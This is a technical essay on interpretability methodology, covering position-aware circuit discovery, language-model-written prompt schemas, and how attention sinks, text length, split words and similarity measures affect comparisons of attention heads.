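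Under full alignment, every prompt comes from one template and has the same number of tokens. In prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the second token is always the noun, so researchers can average the scores at each position. Partial alignment matches only certain tokens. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used 15 templates for indirect object identification. They matched tokens by role, using five that occur in every template: the unrepeated name, the first occurrence of the repeated name, the token after it, the second occurrence, and the last token. Choosing these roles relied on people who had studied the task closely.

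Automatic methods usually do not align positions. They add up an edge's scores over the whole prompt, then keep the edge at every position or at none.

### What adding up the scores can hide

Here are three invented edges in a four-token prompt. "Size" means the score without its sign.

| Edge | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
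| A | 9 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Edge A has the two largest effects in the table, but the plain sum ranks it last because those effects have opposite signs. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation, and it causes an analysis to miss important edges. The plain sum also ranks B above C, although B has only small effects. Haklay and colleagues call this overestimation, and it adds weak edges to the circuit.

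They measured both in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For cancellation, they ranked the edges by the sum of sizes, then ranked them again after letting positive and negative scores cancel within each prompt. For overestimation, they compared the sum of sizes with the largest size at any position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three different subsets of the data. The figures are the percentages of top-ranked edges that differ between two rankings:

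| Edges kept | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| Top 5% | 13.4 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Top 10% | 12.1 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 2.2 |

In a model with 10,000 edges, the top 1% is 100 edges. About 17 of these would change if the pooling method changed, compared with about four if only the prompts changed. Because the rest would stay the same, the pooling method matters most for an analysis that depends on particular edges.

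These comparisons don't show which ranking is right. The plain sum for edge A is a reasonable estimate of the effect of patching that edge at all four tokens at once, which is very small. A researcher would be wrong, however, to conclude from this sum that the edge doesn't matter at any token. Likewise, B's total effect is larger than C's, and B is a poor choice only if the circuit could have kept C at one token and left B out.

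The same issue limits the evidence that different circuits can share one mechanism. In their main tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues made one decision per edge for all positions, so they couldn't tell whether rare and common words used the same edge at different positions. When they recalculated the scores for each position separately, between 64% and 74% of the total score was at the position where the model makes its prediction. In two of the larger models, the edge scores there had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between circuits for words of different frequencies, compared with 0.99 or more for words of similar frequency. The difference is small, but they didn't rerun the search with a separate decision for each position.

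### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching, keeps a separate score for each position. It also adds edges from one position to another, which the formula above doesn't cover because both of its components are at the same token.

These additional edges run through attention. The method replaces one query, key or value with its counterpart from the altered prompt, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient. It therefore calculates the softmax exactly and approximates only the effect of the head's output on the answer.

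Suppose a head mixes values of 4 and 0 from two earlier tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so its output is 3, and the gradient is 0.5. If the altered prompt has a value of 0 at the first token, the output falls to 0 and the value edge scores −3 × 0.5, or −1.5. If the altered key instead shifts the weights to 0.25 and 0.75, the output falls to 1 and the key edge scores −2 × 0.5, or −1. The two scores separate the effect of the value at that token from the effect of how strongly the head attends to it.

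Distinguishing positions makes the graph far larger. For indirect object prompts, GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on average, and Llama-3-8B has about 26 million. To build a circuit, the method starts from the model's output at the last token. It repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into something already in the circuit, until the circuit reaches the chosen size. It then removes anything that isn't connected to the input.

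Haklay and colleagues first tested their position-aware method on the prompts about wars and years, where a correct continuation has to be later than the starting year. They altered each prompt by changing the last two digits of the starting year to "01", and used 500 prompts to find the circuit and another 500 to test it. The resulting circuits matched the model about as well as circuits that ignored position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every token even if the edge matters at only one.

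### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Most datasets don't come from one template. To pool their prompts, Haklay and colleagues divide each one into spans, which are runs of neighbouring tokens with a common role, such as "subject" or "final preposition". The list of spans is called a schema.

A schema turns each prompt's graph into a shared one with a single position per span. The score of an edge e in the shared graph is

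g(e) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ gₓ(e′)

where N is the number of prompts, and the inner sum covers every edge e′ in prompt x that runs between the same components and the same two spans. Take "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted", with one token per word. If an edge scores 3 at "war" in the first prompt, and 2 at "Black" and 1 at "Plague" in the second, its score for the subject span is 3 in both. Matching by absolute index would have compared "war" with "Black" and "lasted" with "Plague".

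Testing a circuit means mapping the shared graph back onto each prompt. If the graph keeps an edge between two spans, each prompt keeps all the corresponding edges between the tokens in those spans.

The formula doesn't completely remove cancellation and overestimation. Scores with opposite signs can still cancel inside a span or between prompts, and a long span can build up a high score from many small effects. In the hand-made schema for indirect object identification, each name has its own span, but "to the store," is a single span. If something important happened at "store" alone, this schema would hide it.

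### Letting a language model write the schema

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one. They showed it three groups of five prompts, asked for a schema for each group, and then asked it to combine the three into one. Claude then applied the combined schema to the prompts, and if it failed on more than a fifth of them, the process started again.

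Claude then divided every prompt in the dataset into spans. A division was valid if the spans were in the right order and each token belonged to exactly one span. When a division was invalid, the researchers told Claude what was wrong and let it try again. They required at least 90% of the prompts to have a valid division and excluded prompts without one. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet this standard, though newer models probably would.

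In the runs they used, which were the best of three attempts for each dataset, 92% to 100% of the divisions were valid, and 82% to 100% of the spans matched a person's application of the same schema. In one of the other attempts, only 48% of the divisions were valid, so the automatic pipeline still needed checking.

A schema that makes sense to a reader may still group tokens that the model treats differently. Haklay and colleagues therefore added a saliency mask, which marks the tokens that most affect the model's answer. They multiplied each token's input vector by its gradient, measured the size of the result, and applied a softmax across the prompt. In a prompt of n tokens, the mask marks a token if its softmax value is more than 1/n. They told Claude to give a token its own span if the mask marked it in many prompts.

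On the year task, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span when it had no mask. With the mask, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. This division matters because the model has to compare the last two digits with its answer.

The mask makes the alignment depend partly on the model under study. This dependence helps find a small circuit, but it means the resulting spans are not independent evidence that the model uses those roles.

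### What the schemas changed

Haklay and colleagues tested the schemas on three tasks. They tested both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on indirect object identification, using three unrelated names in the altered prompts. They tested only GPT-2 small on the year task, because Llama-3-8B splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token and never answered correctly in this format.

The third task tested Llama-3-8B on sentences involving gender stereotypes. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B answered "the nurse" in 65% of such cases. To find the components behind the bias, the researchers kept only prompts where the model gave the stereotyped answer. They replaced removed edges with averages over a mixture of prompts, because any single altered prompt would have favoured some components over others.

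The preferred measure was how often a circuit's most likely next token matched the full model's. In all four combinations of model and task, circuits that distinguished positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't. Schemas written with the mask did about as well as human ones, but small circuits tended to do worse when the schemas were written without it.

Claude's schemas did slightly better than the human schema on indirect object identification in Llama. Researchers had designed the human schema around GPT-2 small, and Haklay and colleagues suggest that a schema should fit both the task and the model. However, they found no significant difference between the schemas for Llama over repeated attempts.

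The stereotype task shows that a smaller circuit isn't always a better account of the model. At some small sizes, the circuits often gave the correct answer, although the full model had given the stereotyped one on every prompt. Adding edges brought the bias back. This reversal was stronger when the circuits distinguished positions. Haklay and colleagues think the circuits may include components that support both answers.

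### When the roles change order

Every prompt must have its spans in the same order, so the two versions of the indirect object task can't be pooled. If "John" is the repeated name, a head at its first occurrence can attend to "Mary" in "Mary and John" but not in "John and Mary", because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. The edge from the unrepeated name to the first occurrence of the repeated name therefore exists in only one version.

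Haklay and colleagues treated the two versions as separate datasets, each with its own schema. Putting both names in one span would have mixed the scores of the name to output and the name to avoid. This choice determines how many circuits the analysis finds, regardless of how many mechanisms the model uses. Separate datasets will produce two circuits, which someone must then compare, while a shared span will produce one.

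Researchers also have no agreed standard for a good schema. They can compare schemas by how small and accurate their circuits are, but they can't use this to decide in advance which tokens to group. Haklay and colleagues leave open whether people would think of the most effective schemas.

### Pairs of equal length

Schemas align different prompts with each other, but edge attribution patching, like ordinary patching, also requires each clean prompt to align token for token with its altered version. *Beyond Patching* adds that the altered prompt should differ only in the feature under study, because otherwise the scores also reflect incidental differences in wording.

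Current tools still depend on such pairs. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library of 13 methods for finding circuits, 11 of which require pairs. The library includes Haklay and colleagues' position-aware method among the methods tested only on GPT-2 and the indirect object identification task.

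The rule applies within pairs, so one pair can be longer than another. When the two prompts in a pair differ in length, CircuitKIT drops the pair by default. It can instead pad the altered prompt with neutral tokens, but the padding adds another difference between the prompts. In a test on harmful and harmless requests, CircuitKIT dropped 69 of 334 pairs, or 21%. The remaining pairs may not be representative, because the way the tokenizer splits words affects which pairs have equal lengths.

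The requirement also rules out inserting a word. "Anna saw Ben." can be paired with "Ben saw Anna." but not with "Yesterday Anna saw Ben.", even though researchers need the extra word to tell attention by absolute index from attention by offset. CircuitKIT's check also rejected altered prompts with an added distracting sentence. Researchers can still find separate circuits for the short and long prompts and compare them, but they can't directly score the effect of the insertion.

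Two of the library's methods avoid the problem by using only clean prompts. One learns which components it can switch off, and the other tracks how much each component contributes to the answer. Seth and colleagues compared six methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified 15 important heads. They checked how many of those heads appeared among each method's 15 highest-scoring components. The three versions of edge attribution patching found nine or ten, while one clean-only method found five and the other found none. The method that found none mostly selected feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, yet its circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well. Pairing can't be the only reason for the difference, because a slower method that also uses pairs found just two of the heads.

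### Where the evidence stands

Even with equal lengths and no doubt about which tokens correspond, the order of a prompt can change which heads an analysis selects. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested this in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. (This is a different team from the one that froze heads at their average patterns.)

Each prompt contained 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose "various" or "successful". Neither answer was correct. The researchers used the term "count effect" for the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They measured it for four orders: all Bs first, all Bs last, alternating, and random.

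For each order, they searched for a small set of heads that accounted for the count effect. They changed the heads' outputs only at the last token, so they didn't have to choose which positions to match. They scored each set on removal and recovery. Removal is the share of the effect that disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero. Recovery is how closely giving the heads their average outputs from the other count reproduces the effect. The search added heads one at a time until removal reached 0.85 and recovery reached 0.70, or until the set had 12 heads.

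| Order | Count effect | Heads | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Bs last | 1.97 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The search selected only layer 10 head 2 when the Bs came first, and 12 other heads when the Bs came last. In the five other models tested, it also selected more heads when the Bs came last, for example six instead of one in GPT-2 and 12 instead of two in Qwen3-4B.

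The difference between one head and 12 partly reflects the size of the count effect, which was eight times as large when the Bs came last. Both scores are relative to that effect. The single head, layer 10 head 2, removed 0.91 of an effect of 0.24, or about 0.22. The first head chosen for Bs last removed 0.14 of an effect of 1.97, or about 0.28, which is slightly more in absolute terms. The search was also limited to 12 heads, and that set never reached the threshold for removal, so the true number could be higher.

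Selecting different heads doesn't prove that the model relies on different heads either. The 12 heads chosen for prompts with Bs last had a recovery score of 0.96 on prompts with Bs first, nearly as high as layer 10 head 2, the single head chosen for those prompts. Layer 10 head 2 scored only 0.13 on prompts with Bs last. The larger set had an advantage, but recovery also varied between sets of the same size. In a separate comparison with eight heads per set, recovery on a different order ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. (A negative score means that patching left a larger error than doing nothing, often because it overshot.) The overlap between two sets is therefore a poor guide to how well one works on the other's prompts.

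Each order except random had only one sequence of symbols for each count, so the repeated runs can't show how much the selection would vary with other prompts. The random order gives some idea of that variation. Three searches there selected eight, seven and six heads, and the two least similar sets shared five of the nine heads that appeared in either. We should therefore expect some variation even when the ordering rule stays the same.

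The additional Bs appear in the same places in both orders, so their positions alone can't explain the result. Whether the Bs come first or last, going from 50 to 150 of them changes symbols 51 to 150 from C to B. Only the 50 symbols on either side differ, with Bs before and Cs after when the Bs come first, and the reverse when they come last. If each symbol added a fixed amount at each position, the two count effects would be equal. They differ by a factor of eight, so the model's response to a symbol must depend on the symbols around it, which position matching alone couldn't have predicted.

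Li and colleagues patched where the heads attended separately from the content they passed on. For layer 10 head 2, patching only the attention pattern gave a recovery score of 0.35, while patching only the content gave 0.88. For three of the heads selected with Bs last, the scores were 0.72 for the pattern and 0.61 for the content. Comparing only attention patterns between the two counts would therefore miss much of layer 10 head 2's effect, and would reveal more about the other three heads.

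The heads also mattered for ordinary language, but the order of the reports made less difference there. Li and colleagues gave the model 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked which state had more support. They removed eight heads selected using only prompts made of symbols, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. Accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points when the reports for one state came first and by 8.2 when they came last, compared with an average of 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Because every set had eight heads, this test couldn't show whether the model needs fewer heads for one order than for another.

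## What besides the alignment can make a head look stable or variable?

Suppose a model puts a start token before every text, and head T now gives this token 0.6 of the full stop's attention. The three words share the other 0.4 in the same proportions as before. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 in "Anna saw Ben." and 0.6, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3 in "Ben saw Anna." If we match them by position, the cosine similarity is 0.3925 / 0.455, or 0.86, up from 0.34. But T still attends to "Anna" six times as much as to either of the other words. A researcher who saw only the 0.86 would probably mistake T for a positional head.

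### Attention sinks

The start token in this example is an attention sink, and 0.6 is a realistic share. In Vig and Belinkov's data, GPT-2 small gave 57% of its attention to the first token, and some heads gave it more than 97%. Oskin found about 60% of Mistral-7B's attention on sinks, with 84% in layer 2 but only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. Here is what such shares would do to T's similarity:

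| Share on the start token | Where a share like this occurs | T's similarity, matched by position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.34 |
| 0.37 | Mistral-7B, layers 0 and 13 | 0.58 |
| 0.57 | GPT-2 small, average | 0.83 |
| 0.84 | Mistral-7B, layer 2 | 0.99 |
| 0.97 | GPT-2 small, most extreme heads | 1.00 |

The averages for the two models aren't directly comparable because the studies counted different tokens. Vig and Belinkov counted only the first token of each sentence. Oskin counted the start token, the first 64 positions, every newline, and any token that received more than 5% of the attention in a 2,048-token passage. That last rule could also include a word whose content was relevant to the head's function.

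Sinks can also make a head look variable, because they aren't always at the start. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to the separator token. Most of their 128-token texts contain two separators, which together would get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. One of them stands between two paragraphs, so its position depends on the length of the first. Hassid and colleagues avoided this problem by giving such markers fixed positions.

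Even a sink at the start may depend on both position and token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start token with the token at position 16 in three models. The start token was still a sink at position 16, and the first position was also still a sink, regardless of which token had moved there.

The simplest remedy is to leave the sink out and rescale the other weights to add up to 1. For T this brings the similarity back to 0.34. But rescaling can make tiny weights look like a clear preference. If a head gives the sink 0.98 and three words 0.014, 0.004 and 0.002, the rescaled weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When Vig and Belinkov measured how spread out attention was, they therefore left out any query token that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token.

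Rescaling also removes real variation in how often a head is active. Oskin counted a head as abstaining when at least 90% of its attention went to sinks. The median head in Mistral-7B abstained for 3.8% of query tokens, but a quarter of the heads did so for at least 22.6%. If a head abstains on one text and attends to names on another, its behaviour has changed, but removing the sink can hide this difference.

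The choice matters a great deal in practice. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) tested ten models and asked which of two heads was more similar to a given pattern of attention, with and without the sink. Between 17% and 47% of the verdicts flipped. The paper recommends measuring separately how much the sink takes and how the rest is divided. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out attention is, splits neatly in this way:

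H = h(s) + (1 − s) · H_content

Here H is −Σ α ln α over all the tokens in a row, s is the sink's share, h(s) is the entropy of the two-way split between the sink and everything else, and H_content is the entropy of the rescaled weights on the other tokens. For T, H_content is 0.74. With a sink share of 0.6, H is 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.74, or 0.97. If the share grows to 0.9, H falls to 0.40, even though T divides its remaining attention among the words in the same proportions. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* reports that growing sinks accounted for 95% of the fall in entropy during training in a model with one billion parameters, but only 30% in one with 70 million. Someone tracking only entropy would have concluded that the larger model's heads were becoming more selective.

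The paper compares two rows using the Aitchison distance, which is based on the logarithms of the ratios between weights. This distance also splits into a sink part and a content part. T's ratio of "Anna" to "saw" is 6 regardless of the sink's weight, so the content part stays at 2.53 for our two sentences. The drawback of using ratios is that a change from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.05 to 0.5, so very small weights can have a large effect.

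### Text length and distance

Adding "Yesterday" to the example sentence diluted the weight on the favoured word, and longer texts dilute it much further. Without a start token, T's weight on "Anna" among n words is 6 / (6 + n − 1), which is 0.75 for three words, 0.06 for 100 and 0.006 for 1,000. For the weight to stay at 0.75 among 1,000 words, T's score for "Anna" would have to rise from 1.79 to 8.

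*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) showed that if a head's scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight shrinks toward zero as the input gets longer. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, the numerator of the softmax is at most exp(δ) times the smallest of the n terms in the denominator. Every weight is therefore at most exp(δ)/n and, by the same reasoning, at least exp(−δ)/n. Both bounds approach zero as n grows.

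How soon this matters depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, ranging from 2.28 to 14.78. At 5.69, even a head that gave one token the highest score and all the others the lowest could put only 7% of its attention on that token. At 14.78, it could put 99.8% there. Sharp attention is therefore possible at ordinary lengths, but many heads will look sharper on a short prompt than on a long one only because there are fewer tokens to divide attention among.

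A comparison of raw weights should therefore use texts of similar length, and rows with a similar number of earlier tokens. Entropy also depends on length, because its maximum for n tokens is ln n. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides entropy by ln n, so that perfectly even attention scores 1 at any length. But this doesn't make all other patterns comparable. For example, if a head always gives half its attention to one token and spreads the rest evenly, its normalised entropy is 0.78 among 10 tokens and 0.60 among 1,000, so it appears to become more focused. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* avoids some of this problem by ranking tokens only against others in the same response.

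Correlations can be misleading for a related reason. If attention to an early token fades as the text grows, it will correlate with anything else that fades. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond the Opening*, which studies how the first word of a reasoning model's working, such as "Okay" or "First", affects the length of what follows. (This word comes after the question, so it isn't the usual attention sink at the start of the text.) They replaced the word, kept the rest of the working fixed, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed at each later position. Positions where the predictions changed more tended to attend more to the first word, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.40.

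Liu and colleagues then subtracted a linear trend over position from each of the two quantities and correlated the residuals. The correlations fell only slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.38, so a steady drift over the text explains little of the relationship. However, a straight line corrects only roughly for dilution by the softmax, which follows a curve closer to 1/n. Better evidence comes from their intervention, in which blocking attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%.

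When the question is about token identity rather than a trend over the text, Oskin's lift already corrects for distance.

### Split words

About 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data consisted of several tokens. They merged each word's tokens by adding the attention weights to them and averaging the weights from them. This method can affect how stable or variable a head looks, and so can the alternatives.

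If a head attends evenly to every token before the full stop, each word in "Anna saw Ben." gets a third of the attention. In "Anna saw Dursley.", where "Dursley" is split into three tokens, each token gets 0.2. Adding the attention on those three tokens gives "Dursley" 0.6 and the other two words 0.2 each, so the head seems to attend more to the longer name, and the similarity between the two attention patterns is 0.87. Averaging over the three tokens instead, then rescaling, gives each word a third again, and the similarity is 1.

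For a focused head, adding the token weights works better than averaging them. Suppose a head gives the last name 0.75 and the other two words 0.125 each, and when the name is "Dursley", it puts all of the 0.75 on "ley". Adding gives 0.75 for both names, so the similarity is 1. Averaging over the three tokens of "Dursley" gives 0.25, or 0.5 after rescaling, and the similarity drops to 0.93. Adding is therefore safer for a head that picks out whole words, and averaging for one that spreads its attention over tokens.

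Averaging the attention *from* a split word causes more trouble. A perfect previous-token head attends from "D" to "saw", from "urs" to "D" and from "ley" to "urs". Once the pieces are merged, a third of the attention from "Dursley" goes to "saw" and two thirds goes to "Dursley" itself, while all of the attention from "Ben" goes to "saw". The similarity between the two is 0.45, although the head followed the same rule for every token. It is better not to merge the pieces for such a head.

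A model may also process split words differently, and no method of merging the pieces can undo that. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) compared how much tokens in split words attend to earlier pieces of the same word with how much unsplit words attend to the previous token in Llama 2-7B. Attention within split words was higher in layers 1 and 2 and lower in layers 3 to 17. The paper explains that the model first gathers the pieces and then needs them less. A researcher could report split and unsplit words separately, or use only words that are single tokens.

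For the model itself, attending to the previous word isn't obviously better than attending to the previous token. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) trained translation models in which seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer had fixed patterns, such as attending to the previous item. One version counted tokens, and the other treated all the pieces of a word as one item. On English-to-German translation, with six encoder and six decoder layers, the token version scored 24.63 on a standard measure of translation quality and the word version scored 24.85, compared with 25.02 for a normal model. The models could evidently learn to work with either unit.

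### The choice of similarity measure

Cosine similarity is only one way to compare two rows of weights p and q. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each row with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

It is 0 for identical rows and ln 2, or 0.69, for rows with no overlap. Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the weights and compares only their order, from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. For head T, matched by position in our two sentences, the three measures give:

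| Measure | Words only | With a start token at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding the start token makes the rows look more alike on every measure, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem of sinks. If the sink has the same share of attention in both rows, the divergence is multiplied by the share left for the other tokens, here 0.4. Cosine similarity squares the weights, so the largest one counts even more.

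The measures can also disagree sharply. The rows 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 have a cosine similarity of 0.999 and a divergence of only 0.01, but their rank correlation is 0 because the order of the four small weights is reversed. In a long text nearly all the weights are tiny, so rank correlation mostly reflects tokens that get little of the head's attention. Rank correlation is suitable for studying how a head weights many tokens relative to one another, but would be a poor choice for a head that attends to one token at a time.

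Correlations can also mislead in models with a causal mask, because the cells for later tokens are zero in every pattern. Including these cells makes patterns look more similar than they are. For T's two rows, the Pearson correlation is −0.5, but adding three masked cells to each row raises it to 0.09. Cosine similarity doesn't change, because zeros add nothing to its sums. *SlimKV* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that attention needs, leaves out the masked cells when it computes correlations. It also separately compares the total attention at each distance and the total attention to each position, which gives some idea of where two patterns differ.

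### Comparing retrained models on shared prompts

All of these problems come together when researchers ask whether two training runs produce the same heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, changing only the random starting values between runs of the same configuration. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each 12-layer model. A head in one copy has no designated partner in another, so they searched for one:

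1. Run both copies on the same prompt, write out each head's whole attention pattern as one long list, and take the cosine similarity between a head in the first copy and a head in the same layer of the second.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the second copy, and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result over all the other copies. This is the head's stability.

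In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were usually the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to be matched with one in any layer raised the scores slightly but did not change the trend. Training with AdamW, a variant of the Adam training algorithm that handles the penalty on large weights differently, made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely affected prediction quality.

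Both copies read the same prompts, so no alignment is necessary. Using 100 prompts also makes a false match like the one between P and T on "Anna saw Ben." less likely. But a cell in the same position always has the same tokens in both copies, so a high score doesn't show whether the two heads follow positions or tokens.

The published procedure has no step that removes sinks, and the models' settings add a start token by default. Suppose two heads both give 0.6 of every row to the start token, and each puts the other 0.4 on a single token that differs between the heads. Their similarity in a single row is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, even though they overlap only on the sink. If the shares in layer 5 were that large, sinks could account for all of its 0.70 similarity. With a share of 0.3 and the rest again on single tokens, a total of 0.70 would require a similarity of about 0.64 on the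 remaining tokens. Bali and colleagues don't report the shares, but they have released their models and code, so anyone could repeat the analysis without the first column.

If these models resemble GPT-2 small, whose first layers attend little to the first token, sinks are less likely to explain the perfect score in layer 1. They might instead make the dip in the middle layers look smaller than it is, because removing them would lower those layers' scores more than the first layer's.

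Redundancy may also contribute to the contrast. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a layer are more alike in early and late layers than in middle layers. When all eight candidates are alike, if one is a good match, the others will be too. Several heads may also share the same best match. A layer of near-duplicates can therefore score well even if each head doesn't have a separate counterpart.

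To test the effect of prompt length, Bali and colleagues cut 20 texts to between 5 and 50 words. Stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall is automatic, because all heads have the same value in the first row's single cell, and that row is a smaller share of a longer prompt. For example, two heads that each attend to one token per row, and never to the same one after the first row, have a similarity of 1/6 with six rows and 1/51 with 51.

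A shared sink limits how far similarity falls in longer prompts. In the example with a share of 0.6, the similarity over the whole pattern would drop only from 0.78 with six rows to 0.70 with 51. If stability falls much more than this, the heads probably differ in what they attend to. Comparing the same early rows in the short and long prompts would help, because later words can't affect those rows in a causal model, so any fall would have to come from the added rows.

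Before Bali and colleagues, *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) also looked for the best match for heads in different models, but used three measures: the size of the difference between two patterns, the Pearson correlation for each word, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each word. Reporting several measures shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them, though all three are sensitive to sinks.

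### Comparing weights without any input

Comparing the heads' learned matrices avoids the need for prompts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does this for heads within one model. Each token's vector in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but a head's query, key and value matrices each respond only to a 64-dimensional part of that space, called a subspace. The head's output matrix also writes into a 64-dimensional subspace.

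The projection kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap. It finds the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. It then finds the next closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on for all 64 pairs. The score is

PK = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the directions in pair i. Identical subspaces score 64, and subspaces at right angles score 0. In three dimensions, the floor and a wall of a room share one direction, the line where they meet, and are otherwise at right angles, so their score is 1.

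Two random subspaces of this size would score 64² / 768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even modest overlap stands out. According to the paper, however, this should not be treated as a strict significance test, because the scores of real matrices vary more widely, even for pairings that show little structure.

To test the kernel, the researchers used groups of heads with known roles in GPT-2 small, such as name movers and induction heads. They compared matrices of the same type, for example queries with queries. Pairs of heads from the same group scored higher than other pairs about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An older measure from Elhage and colleagues, which gives more weight to the directions that a matrix amplifies most, scored 79%. The kernel's lead was clearer in the share of top-ranked pairs that were correct, but pairs from the same group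 were so rare that most of the top pairs were still wrong.

The score is computed without any text, so sinks, text length and split words can't distort it. But because each pair of matrices gets one number, the score doesn't show which tokens a head attends to or whether the head behaves differently on two inputs. The kernel also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which change the vectors that heads take as input. In many newer models, several heads share key and value matrices, so those heads get tied scores on the shared matrices.

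Comparing heads' subspaces can't directly replace Bali and colleagues' method. Two training runs may store the same information along different directions, so heads that do the same job could have subspaces that barely overlap. Comparing attention patterns avoids this problem because the heads from both runs attend to the same tokens.

Weights can still help identify heads worth examining. In GPT-2 small, layer 4 head 7 had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads, which suggested that it collects information and passes it on. But the researchers had to look at its attention patterns to confirm that it mostly attends from each token to itself.
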